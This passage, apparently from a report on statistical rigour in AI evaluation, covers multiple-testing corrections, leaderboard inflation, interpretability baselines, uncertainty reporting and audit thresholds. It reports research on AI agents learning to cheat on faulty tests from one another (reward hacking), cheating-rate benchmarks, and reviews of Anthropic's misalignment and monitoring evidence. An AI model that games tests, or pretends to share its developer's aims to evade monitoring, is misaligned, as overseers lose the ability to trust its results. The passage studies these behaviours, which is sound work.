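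Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to deception, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level. On average, 819 will look significant, even if the features are correlated. If a developer compares two versions of a model on 20 independent harm categories at the same level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

False positives can also outnumber real findings. If 200 of the 16,384 features respond to deception and each test has 80% power, the search will find about 160 of them along with 809 false positives, so about 83% of the significant results will be false.

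### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used in its uplift trial, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, so with eight tests the cut-off for each is 0.625%. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5%.

Holm's method sorts the P values from smallest to largest. With eight tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first P value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.

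The Benjamini-Hochberg method also sorts the P values, but it compares the one at rank $i$ of $m$ with

$$\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share of false findings. It finds the highest rank that passes, then accepts that result and every smaller P value. The table applies all three methods to eight invented P values, with $q$ at 5%.

| Rank | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
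|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six results are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth P value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off, but it still counts as significant because the fifth is below its own.

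Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the share of findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the study. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, while the guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm hold however the tests are related.

In the example with 200 real features, Benjamini-Hochberg with $q$ at 10% would find about 40 of them with four false positives, if the tests are independent. Bonferroni would find only about six, with a 5% chance of any false positive. Benjamini-Hochberg is therefore better for making a shortlist, and Bonferroni or Holm is better for supporting a claim that one particular feature represents deception. Bringing each test back to 80% power under Bonferroni would take only about four times as many text excerpts.

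### Corrections in feature searches

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but no link of its own to the labels. A feature counts as a finding only if it is more useful than its copy by some margin. The number of copies that are more useful than their originals by the same margin estimates how many findings are false.

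Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a 10% target, 129 features passed as related to sentiment. Choosing features by activity did not bias the test, because the choice ignored the sentiment labels, but it left out rarer features.

Enkhbayar overstates the result in two ways. The 10% target limits the average share of false findings over many studies, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The features that failed may have links too weak for the test to detect, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that they are noise is too strong. The method also assumes feature activity follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are usually inactive.

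Passing a correction for multiple testing doesn't show that a feature affects the model's answers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each task, and measured the effects of changing them on a separate set of 1,755. When they switched off single features, predictions based on each feature's association with the answer got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients.

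### The best of many

Researchers often pick out results without a formal test, by trying a probe on every layer and reporting the best one, or by looking through thousands of features and showing the most striking. The highest observed score usually reflects chance as well as a good true score, so it tends to be too high.

If a probe has the same true accuracy of 70% on each of 32 layers, and each layer is tested on 100 examples, the standard error for each layer is 4.6 points. The highest of 32 independent scores would average about 79%, or 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy. Real layers share the same test examples, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve this upward bias to just under 5 points.

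The problem is worse when searching features because there are more of them. If 16,384 useless features each sort 20 passages into honest and deceptive at random, about three will get at least 18 right. On 20 new passages, those three would each get about ten right. Fresh data removes the bias because their high scores on the old passages were due to chance, which has no effect on the new ones.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared choosing a layer on test data with choosing it on separate validation data, using models of brain recordings. Choosing on test data raised the chosen layer's score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. In nine of 36 cases, it changed whether the chosen layer beat the final one. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference between layers, because choosing on validation data can select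 a worse layer.

When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace a separate test set. An inner loop chooses the layer and settings using part of the data, and an outer loop scores that choice on the rest, rotating until every example has been in the test part. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that this can't correct wrong labels or an unrepresentative sample. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same data also biases the score, even though no model is trained.

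The bias isn't always large. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found differences of only +0.005 and −0.026 between ordinary and nested cross-validation for probes on two models. But the ordinary version used one fixed setting rather than the best of the ten available, so there was little selection bias to find.

Striking examples need the same caution. Guo and colleagues illustrate their argument with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they chose the rule for selecting this example after the main analysis. The example is a useful illustration, but the evidence for their claim is the result over all the features.

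### Leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, re-ranked the models, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling for the smaller sample, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

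That correction is small, but so are the advances it affects. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were under 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

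The lowest score in a safety test tends to be an underestimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate was the lowest among the 20 models on Gray Swan's test, so its rate on new scenarios would probably be somewhat higher.

Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, to re-analyse the scores of nine models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted P value of 0.065.

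All three gaps narrowly miss significance after Holm's correction. In an ordinary uncorrected test, their P values are about 0.02 to 0.03, so each would be significant on its own. All 36 differences would also be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chandrahas had only total scores, so could not pair the models' answers by question, and notes that pairing would probably make more of the gaps significant. If the models' results had a correlation of just 0.3 across questions, all three gaps would pass Holm's correction. The re-analysis is therefore stronger evidence that rankings need error bars than that these models were tied.

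### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested, it found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods can produce plausible findings in networks that have learned nothing.

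The paper's simplest example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Over 300 sentences, many of the model's internal patterns correlated at the 5% significance level with whether a film review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these findings.

On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of a trained BERT model detected sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. As with SAEs trained on random models, the signal comes from the input, since a word such as "terrible" reveals a review's sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove this finding, because the probes really do detect sentiment, but it would be a mistake to attribute the finding to what the model learned.

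To test for this, a researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ networks that lack whatever the claim is about. If $b$ of them score at least as well as the real model, the P value is

$$P = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

The paper notes that 20 random networks are enough for a P value below 0.05. This holds for one test, but a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers requires at least 239 networks. Comparing the real model's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer networks, because it is a single test, and it still accounts for the search across layers.

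The paper recommends several kinds of comparison, which test different explanations.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The input and the network's design produce the finding without any learning |
| One block of layers random | The finding doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Internal activity rotated at random | The finding doesn't depend on particular units or directions |
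| Labels shuffled | The method finds patterns in arbitrary labels |
| Partly trained model | The finding was already there earlier in training |

Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual units or features, but not claims about linear probes, which generally do equally well after it. Random weights can also be too strict a comparison if the claim is only that the information is present. In a test on place names, the word representations already contained much of the geographical information. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better than random layers applied to the same representations, so the model had learned something more about geography.

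### When a correction hides a harm

Corrections reduce false positives at the cost of more false negatives, which in a safety test may be harms that nobody notices.

Suppose an update makes a model worse in one of 20 harm categories, and the test for each category has 80% power at the 5% significance level. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.25%, which reduces each test's power to 41%. Correcting for all 20 tests therefore raises the chance of missing the harm from 20% to 59%.

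Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem. The European regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) calls a correction "counterproductive" when many tests are used to flag possible risks. Benda (2017) repeats this advice in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on a newer guideline. The US regulator, the FDA, accepts in its guidance that corrections can be appropriate for safety tests but notes that missed effects are usually the greater concern.

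Testing each category without a correction for multiple tests is prudent when a false alarm does little damage and a missed harm does a lot. The developer can then retest the flagged categories on fresh prompts. If both tests use the 5% level, a category with no real change has at most a 0.25% chance of being flagged both times, the same as under Bonferroni. A real harm has a 64% chance of being flagged both times, compared with a 41% chance of being flagged under Bonferroni. If the retest uses four times as many prompts, it will almost never miss a harm that the first test found, and overall power stays close to 80%. Usually only one or two categories will need a retest.

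When the developer has to prove that a capability is absent, a false positive is a false certification, so correcting for multiple tests makes certification harder rather than easier. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include Bonferroni among their corrections for testing several capabilities at once. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 capabilities, showing that the success rate is below 1% takes 597 trials without a success for each one, instead of 299.

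The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the model has to pass all of them. EMEA applies this rule to drugs that must succeed on several measures, since the company can't choose the best result. If a model is unsafe in any category, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. But a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass them all only 12% of the time.

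| Claim | Error to guard against | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| This feature, found in a search, represents deception | False finding | Bonferroni or Holm, then fresh data |
| These features deserve further study | Too many false findings | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| The update may have made something worse | Missed harm | Uncorrected alarm, then a retest |
| The model passes on some of 20 dangerous capabilities | False certification | Bonferroni or Holm |
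| The model passes on all 20 | False certification | No correction, but enough trials for each |

The dispute over OpenAI's uplift trial was partly about which error mattered more.

### Preregistration

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many were run. That number is often unknown, because an analyst can try several ways of excluding data, scoring answers or choosing a threshold, and report only one. If five independent analyses each have a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Mahale's preregistered grid of circuit analyses shows how many defensible choices there can be.

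Preregistration deals with this by fixing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis in a dated record before anyone sees the results. Under the FDA guidance, only planned analyses can count as confirmatory. Researchers can still explore the data, but they have to label their findings as exploratory and test them again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its testing requirements, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses.

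*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. Agents received instructions not to cheat and programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, from six repetitions of 14 problems. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

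Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and predicted range of results. Holm's correction covered the comparisons within each experiment, but not across all 17 experiments. If no effect were real and the experiments were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be up to 58%. The main effects are too large for this to matter. Vaid kept the protocols in the project's repository and plans to release them with the published article, so outside readers can't yet check them against the results.

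Vaid planned the pooled analysis after the experiments but before fitting the first pooled model. One version of the analysis dropped any set of results with no cheating in either condition. This excluded Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated, so that version's pooled estimate describes only models that sometimes cheat.

### What counts as one agent?

Vaid reports a total sample of 20,111 agents, but in the two experiments with several rounds, this counts the same agent again in each round. Counting each agent once reduces the total to about 12,400. About 80% of the 20,111 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. For a claim about AI models in general, the sample is eight models, six commercial and two small open ones.

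In the experiments with a prepared record, agents worked separately, so it is reasonable to count each agent as one observation when making claims about the problems tested. For claims about other problems, the number of problems (14) matters more than the number of agents (84). The largest effects are still clear by this stricter standard. In one experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, with 78 agents in each condition. Even if each condition provided only as much information as 13 independent agents, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

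Agents that interact are not independent observations. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. One early act of cheating can affect hundreds of later decisions, so the natural unit of analysis is the network. These networks supplied 9,167 of the 20,111 observations.

On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. The published counts imply four networks in each group. Even if every warned network had less cheating than every silent one, an exact test on the eight networks would give a P value of 0.029. Cheating also reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, but this comparison appears to include only two networks of each type. If so, the lowest possible P value from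 the same test is 0.33, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power for this comparison.

Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Chance can't easily explain a gap that large, but cheating spread only on the first of the two problems. None of the 3,055 observations on the second showed cheating. One cheat can therefore spread widely through these networks, but two problems are too few to estimate how often that happens.

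## How often do papers and system cards report their uncertainty?

Most papers that introduce a benchmark for language models don't report uncertainty when they compare scores. The largest count found that only 16% did. Researchers have checked far fewer of the reports that developers publish with their models, and nobody seems to have done a similar count for interpretability papers.

### Benchmark papers

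*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers were published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search reduced an initial 46,114 articles to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts to leave 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445.

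This measure is broad, since any kind of uncertainty estimate or test counts. It doesn't give separate rates for intervals, repeated runs or corrections for multiple comparisons. It also doesn't give a rate for safety benchmarks, although about 36 of the papers concerned alignment.

The experts' coding was only moderately consistent. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen papers and gave the same answer 68% of the time on average, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. The published agreement table omits the question about statistics. But coding errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If reviewers missed half the papers that used statistics and wrongly counted 5% of the rest as using them, the true share would be 24%, by the formula used earlier to correct a judge's errors.

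The automated screening is harder to assess because Bean and colleagues checked it on 50 articles, only nine of which were relevant. The model kept eight of the nine, so the 95% interval for the share of relevant articles it keeps is 57% to 98%. Relevant papers that the model missed would bias the 16% figure only if they reported uncertainty more or less often than the included papers.

Few benchmarks choose their items at random, though confidence intervals assume random sampling. Of the 445 benchmarks, 7.0% used only random sampling, 12.3% used only readily available datasets, and another 27.0% used such datasets in part.

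The count leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything published since 2024. Reporting may have improved, because Miller's guide to error bars came out too late to influence most of these papers. But no newer count seems to have replaced this one. *EvalSafetyGap*, which surveyed 373 studies published up to June 2026, still cites the 16% figure.

For agent evaluations, we have general claims about how often uncertainty is reported, but no counts. Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers report a single run per task, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) says that many benchmarks report single-run results without intervals or replication. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks that reported scores without formal intervals or tests, which it attributes to the cost of running agents: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench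 and OSWorld. These are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often agent benchmarks leave out uncertainty.

### Seeds, settings and corrections

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that four (10%, 95% interval 4% to 23%) reported more than one training run or a spread across runs. Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled disagreements.

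Training a large model twice is expensive, and claims about only the released model don't require it. But many reports on large models also claim that a new design or training method improved the model. Without repeated training runs, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random seed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked whether published results come with the settings needed to rerun the test. Its database held 101,955 results in June 2026, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6%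 of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports but not in the database.

Omitting evaluation settings from a report can matter more than omitting confidence intervals. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The 14.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance in the choice of problems or the model's answers can't explain it. A confidence interval around any one of the scores would have excluded at least one of the others.

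The check by Reuel and colleagues doesn't cover seeds or sampling error, but a companion database could help fill that gap. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for evaluation results, with optional fields for standard errors and confidence intervals. Contributors had added more than 200,000 results by May 2026. The share with those fields filled in would be a lower limit on how often the original sources reported uncertainty, because contributors may leave out intervals that a source included.

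No survey appears to have counted how often evaluation papers correct for multiple comparisons.

### Developers' reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for that test, but OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. Google's report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included.

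None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Three reports are too few to estimate a rate, and the 2026 system cards may differ.

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly results from related prompts or repeated answers were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

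Readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a harm rate alone, because a rate of 1% could come from one failure in 100 trials or from 100 in 10,000.

### Four out of 328 what?

Kaur doesn't name the one result that had both numbers, but Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 is among the nine and fits the description. The test described earlier had five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts, but even these exact counts leave the harm rate per response unclear.

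If Anthropic flagged a prompt when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses. The table shows these two extremes, with one interval that treats all 1,640 responses as independent and another that treats the prompts as the sample.

| Harmful responses per flagged prompt | Total | Rate per response | Interval, responses independent | Interval, prompts as the sample |
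|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 of 1,640 | 0.24% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 20 of 1,640 | 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.9% | 0.5% to 3.1% |

The published counts are therefore compatible with a rate per response from 0.1% to 3.1%. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report mentions that about half the responses to one flagged prompt were affected, so the truth probably lies between the two rows. The data don't establish that the rate is below 1%, although simply dividing four by 1,640 would suggest that it clearly is.

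The rate per prompt, 1.2%, estimates how often an attacker would get at least one harmful response by sending a similar prompt five times. It would rise with more attempts, as it did when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A count like this is usable only if the developer states whether it refers to prompts or responses, and how many responses to each flagged prompt were harmful.

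### Interpretability papers

No survey seems to have counted how often interpretability researchers repeat an analysis with new seeds, resample their data or compare their results with those from random networks. The closest is *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which measures how often papers' claims go beyond their causal evidence. Its main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model. The paper warns against treating its results as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

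Three papers from 2026 illustrate the range of practice, though they are not a representative sample. In March, *Interpretability without actionability* reported Wilson intervals for proportions, bootstrap intervals for its probes and paired tests for comparisons between interventions. It also gave the seed (42) for one of its bootstraps. Publishing a seed lets other people reproduce the numbers, but it doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. A survey that counted papers "reporting seeds" would need to separate those that publish a seed from those that report variation across seeds.

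*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) ran 99 null trials, and none produced a result as strong as the real one. That gives a P value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials. The paper reports that the true chance of such a result under the null hypothesis could be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. It also notes that its averages for each model have no confidence intervals.

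*The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026) applied a correction for multiple comparisons to 224 claims registered for testing. The correction kept 220 of them at a false discovery rate of 5.1%, so on average about 11 of the 220 could be false. The paper audited working language models on 16 combinations of model and task but ran each audit only once, so the correction doesn't show how many of the claims would pass a second audit.

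### Why a "yes" on a checklist is not enough

Some machine-learning conferences require authors to state in a checklist whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. The guidelines, reprinted in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), allow authors to answer "yes" if error bars, intervals or tests accompany at least the experiments that support the main claims. Authors should also state what source of variation the error bars capture, the method used to calculate them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

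A paper can report variation that has little to do with its main claim. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, reports standard deviations across responses to each question. These show how consistently a model answers the same question, but not how much its score would change with new questions.

Leaving out the variation between questions can make the standard error much smaller. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, with each answer scored from 0 to 100. Scores on the same question have a standard deviation of 5 points, and average scores on different questions have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the overall score is 0.16 points if it counts only the variation between responses to the same question. Including the variation between questions raises it to 2.0 points, more than 12 times as much.

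In its answer to the same checklist question, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) cites bootstrap 95% confidence intervals but does not specify what the researchers resampled. Resampling questions, answers or training runs would give different intervals.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) answers "yes" based on exact intervals for its scoring method, and discloses that it did not adjust them for the number of models and metrics. Unadjusted intervals are reasonable for describing each result separately, and the paper does not claim that all the intervals hold at once. But among many such intervals, at least one will probably miss the true value.

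Authors who answer "no" often have a practical reason. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), an agent benchmark, cites the cost of rerunning commercial models and adds that one of its measures, which requires success on all of several attempts, captures variation between trials. That measure reflects an agent's consistency, but it is estimated from a limited set of tasks and needs its own interval. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of agents that operate computers, also answers "no" and reports neither repeated runs nor intervals.

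Cost is a good reason not to repeat a test, but it doesn't justify leaving out intervals altogether, because anyone with the score for each task can calculate an interval over tasks without running the model again.

*FlyAOC*, which tests agents on research about fruit-fly genes, is a good example. It calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling the genes, which serve as the test items, so the intervals account for similarity among results for the same gene. The paper states that the intervals don't cover variation between runs, and it describes small gaps between models only as patterns in the observed scores.

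## What evidence should an auditor demand?

An auditor should demand more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. In tests of how often a model does harm, the severity of those consequences determines how many trials are needed. Researchers have also proposed pass marks for interpretability, but these are based largely on convention.

### A threshold based on costs

Kaur compares the cost of releasing a dangerous model with the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let $L$ be the first cost divided by the second, and $O$ the odds before the test that the model is dangerous. (In the section on rare harms, $L$ stood for a likelihood ratio.) Releasing the model is the better choice if

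$$P(\text{dangerous}) \times \text{cost of a miss} \le P(\text{acceptable}) \times \text{cost of a delay}$$

Rearranging this shows that the odds of danger after the test must be at most $1/L$. Those odds equal $O$ multiplied by $\Lambda$, the probability of the test result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. The requirement is therefore

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O}$$

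Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as not before the test. To justify release, the test result must be at least 100 times as probable for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one.

To turn this into a number of trials, Kaur assumes that the acceptable model does harm half as often as the dangerous one. If the dangerous model's harm rate is $p$, a test with no failures needs

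$$n \ge \frac{\ln(L\,O)}{\ln\dfrac{1-p/2}{1-p}} \approx \frac{2\ln(L\,O)}{p}$$

independent trials. The table applies the formula to several costs and starting beliefs.

| Cost of a miss, in delays | Chance of danger before the test | Clean trials if $p$ is 1% | Clean trials if $p$ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 458 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 50% | 915 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,372 | 138,145 |
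| 100 | 10% | 478 | 48,156 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 201 |

The number of trials needed depends only weakly on the cost ratio, because the ratio enters the formula through a logarithm. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 requires 50% more trials, while testing for a harm 100 times rarer requires about 100 times as many. An auditor and a developer who disagree about the exact ratio can still agree on roughly how large the test should be, if they agree on which harm rate matters.

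The starting belief can matter far more. If the auditor accepts that the chance of danger is only 1%, the rule allows release after two clean prompts, although a model with a harm rate of 1% would pass that test 98% of the time. Nearly all the support for release then comes from the starting belief, so the auditor should ask what evidence supports it.

Kaur treats a miss as equally bad, relative to a delay, at every harm rate, which is hard to justify for harms of ordinary severity. A model that does harm once in 10,000 answers causes a hundredth as much harm as one that does harm in 1% of answers. If a miss at the higher rate is as bad as 100 delays, a miss at the lower rate should be about as bad as one delay, and at even odds the rule would then require no test. Demanding 92,000 trials makes sense when a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

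An auditor can accept a test that produced a harmful answer if it included more trials. At a harm rate of 1%, one harmful answer raises the number of trials required from 915 to 1,053.

### Pass marks for interpretability

Kaur suggests a similar calculation should be possible for interpretability findings and human uplift trials, but leaves it to later work. In the meantime, three of the papers on repeated analyses propose thresholds for acceptable stability.

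| Finding | Proposed pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples | Tentative suggestion |
| Scores for feature labels | Reliability of at least 0.5, and top features that overlap at least twice as much as chance | Convention |
| A statement based on a circuit | The same statement from 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses | Argument for the rule, convention for the percentages |

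Méloux and colleagues stress that their figure of 0.8 needs wider discussion. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 89% of their edges, but an average can hide serious disagreement. If 90 of 100 bootstrap samples lead to one circuit and the other ten lead to a second circuit with no edges in common, the mean index is 0.82, which still passes. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole distribution, which Méloux and colleagues found sometimes had several peaks in GPT-2 small.

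van der Ben and colleagues take their reliability threshold from a general guideline that treats values below 0.5 as poor. At exactly 0.5, half the variance in scores is noise, so a feature that scores ten points above average in one run would be expected to score only about five points above it in the next. None of the four label scores they studied reached 0.5 on either model when they drew new excerpts.

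Their second threshold, twice the overlap expected by chance, is very lenient. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a method needs an average of only about 0.8 shared features to pass. It could pass even if it replaced nine of its top ten features in each run. The two thresholds are reasonable as minimum conditions for comparing results, which is how Van der Ben and colleagues describe them, but they are too weak to support a safety claim about a particular feature.

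Mahale argues that the purpose of an audit is for two competent auditors to reach the same conclusion. Anyone filing a statement about a model must first list the defensible analyses, cite a published source for each choice, and provide fixed code that turns each circuit into a statement. The filed statement passes if a large enough share of the analyses lead to it, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct.

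That argument doesn't determine what percentage of analyses must lead to the same statement, and the loosest option falls well short of Mahale's own ideal. If 80% of analyses lead to one statement, two randomly chosen analyses will disagree 32% to 36% of the time. At 95%, they will disagree about 10% of the time. The most common statement in Mahale's study came from only 41% of analyses, so it failed to meet any of the thresholds.

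All three pass marks measure whether a result can be repeated, which is necessary but not enough to show that it is true. A scoring method with a consistent bias would pass easily. When a developer plans to use a feature or probe as an alarm, the auditor can learn more by testing the alarm directly, because the auditor can weigh the consequences of its misses and false alarms.

### What official documents ask for

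The EU's AI Act, which Mahale quotes, will require providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations".

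None of these passages sets a sample size or a required level of agreement between analysts. A provider could therefore file an explanation based on one circuit from one analysis, and a second analyst could produce an explanation that contradicts it. Mahale's rule is meant to fill that gap, but regulators don't have to use it.

The main American commitment to outside evaluation is voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

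Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and should hold no equity in the company. These criteria of expertise and independence help identify auditors who are likely to ask good questions, but they don't specify how much evidence would be enough.

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, described in the first section, concerns statistical method, but auditors can use it too. They can ask the developer which of the two a claim refers to, and then check that the interval was calculated for that kind of accuracy.

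### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that conflict with what the company intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

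Their main criticisms weren't about sample size.

- **Test design:** They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. More trials with the same methods wouldn't settle this, but running them on models with known misalignment would help.
- **Monitoring:** Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
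- **Access:** They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they were assessing Anthropic's account of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.

In the report, Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, based on its earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which raises the statistical question of whether the four are independent.

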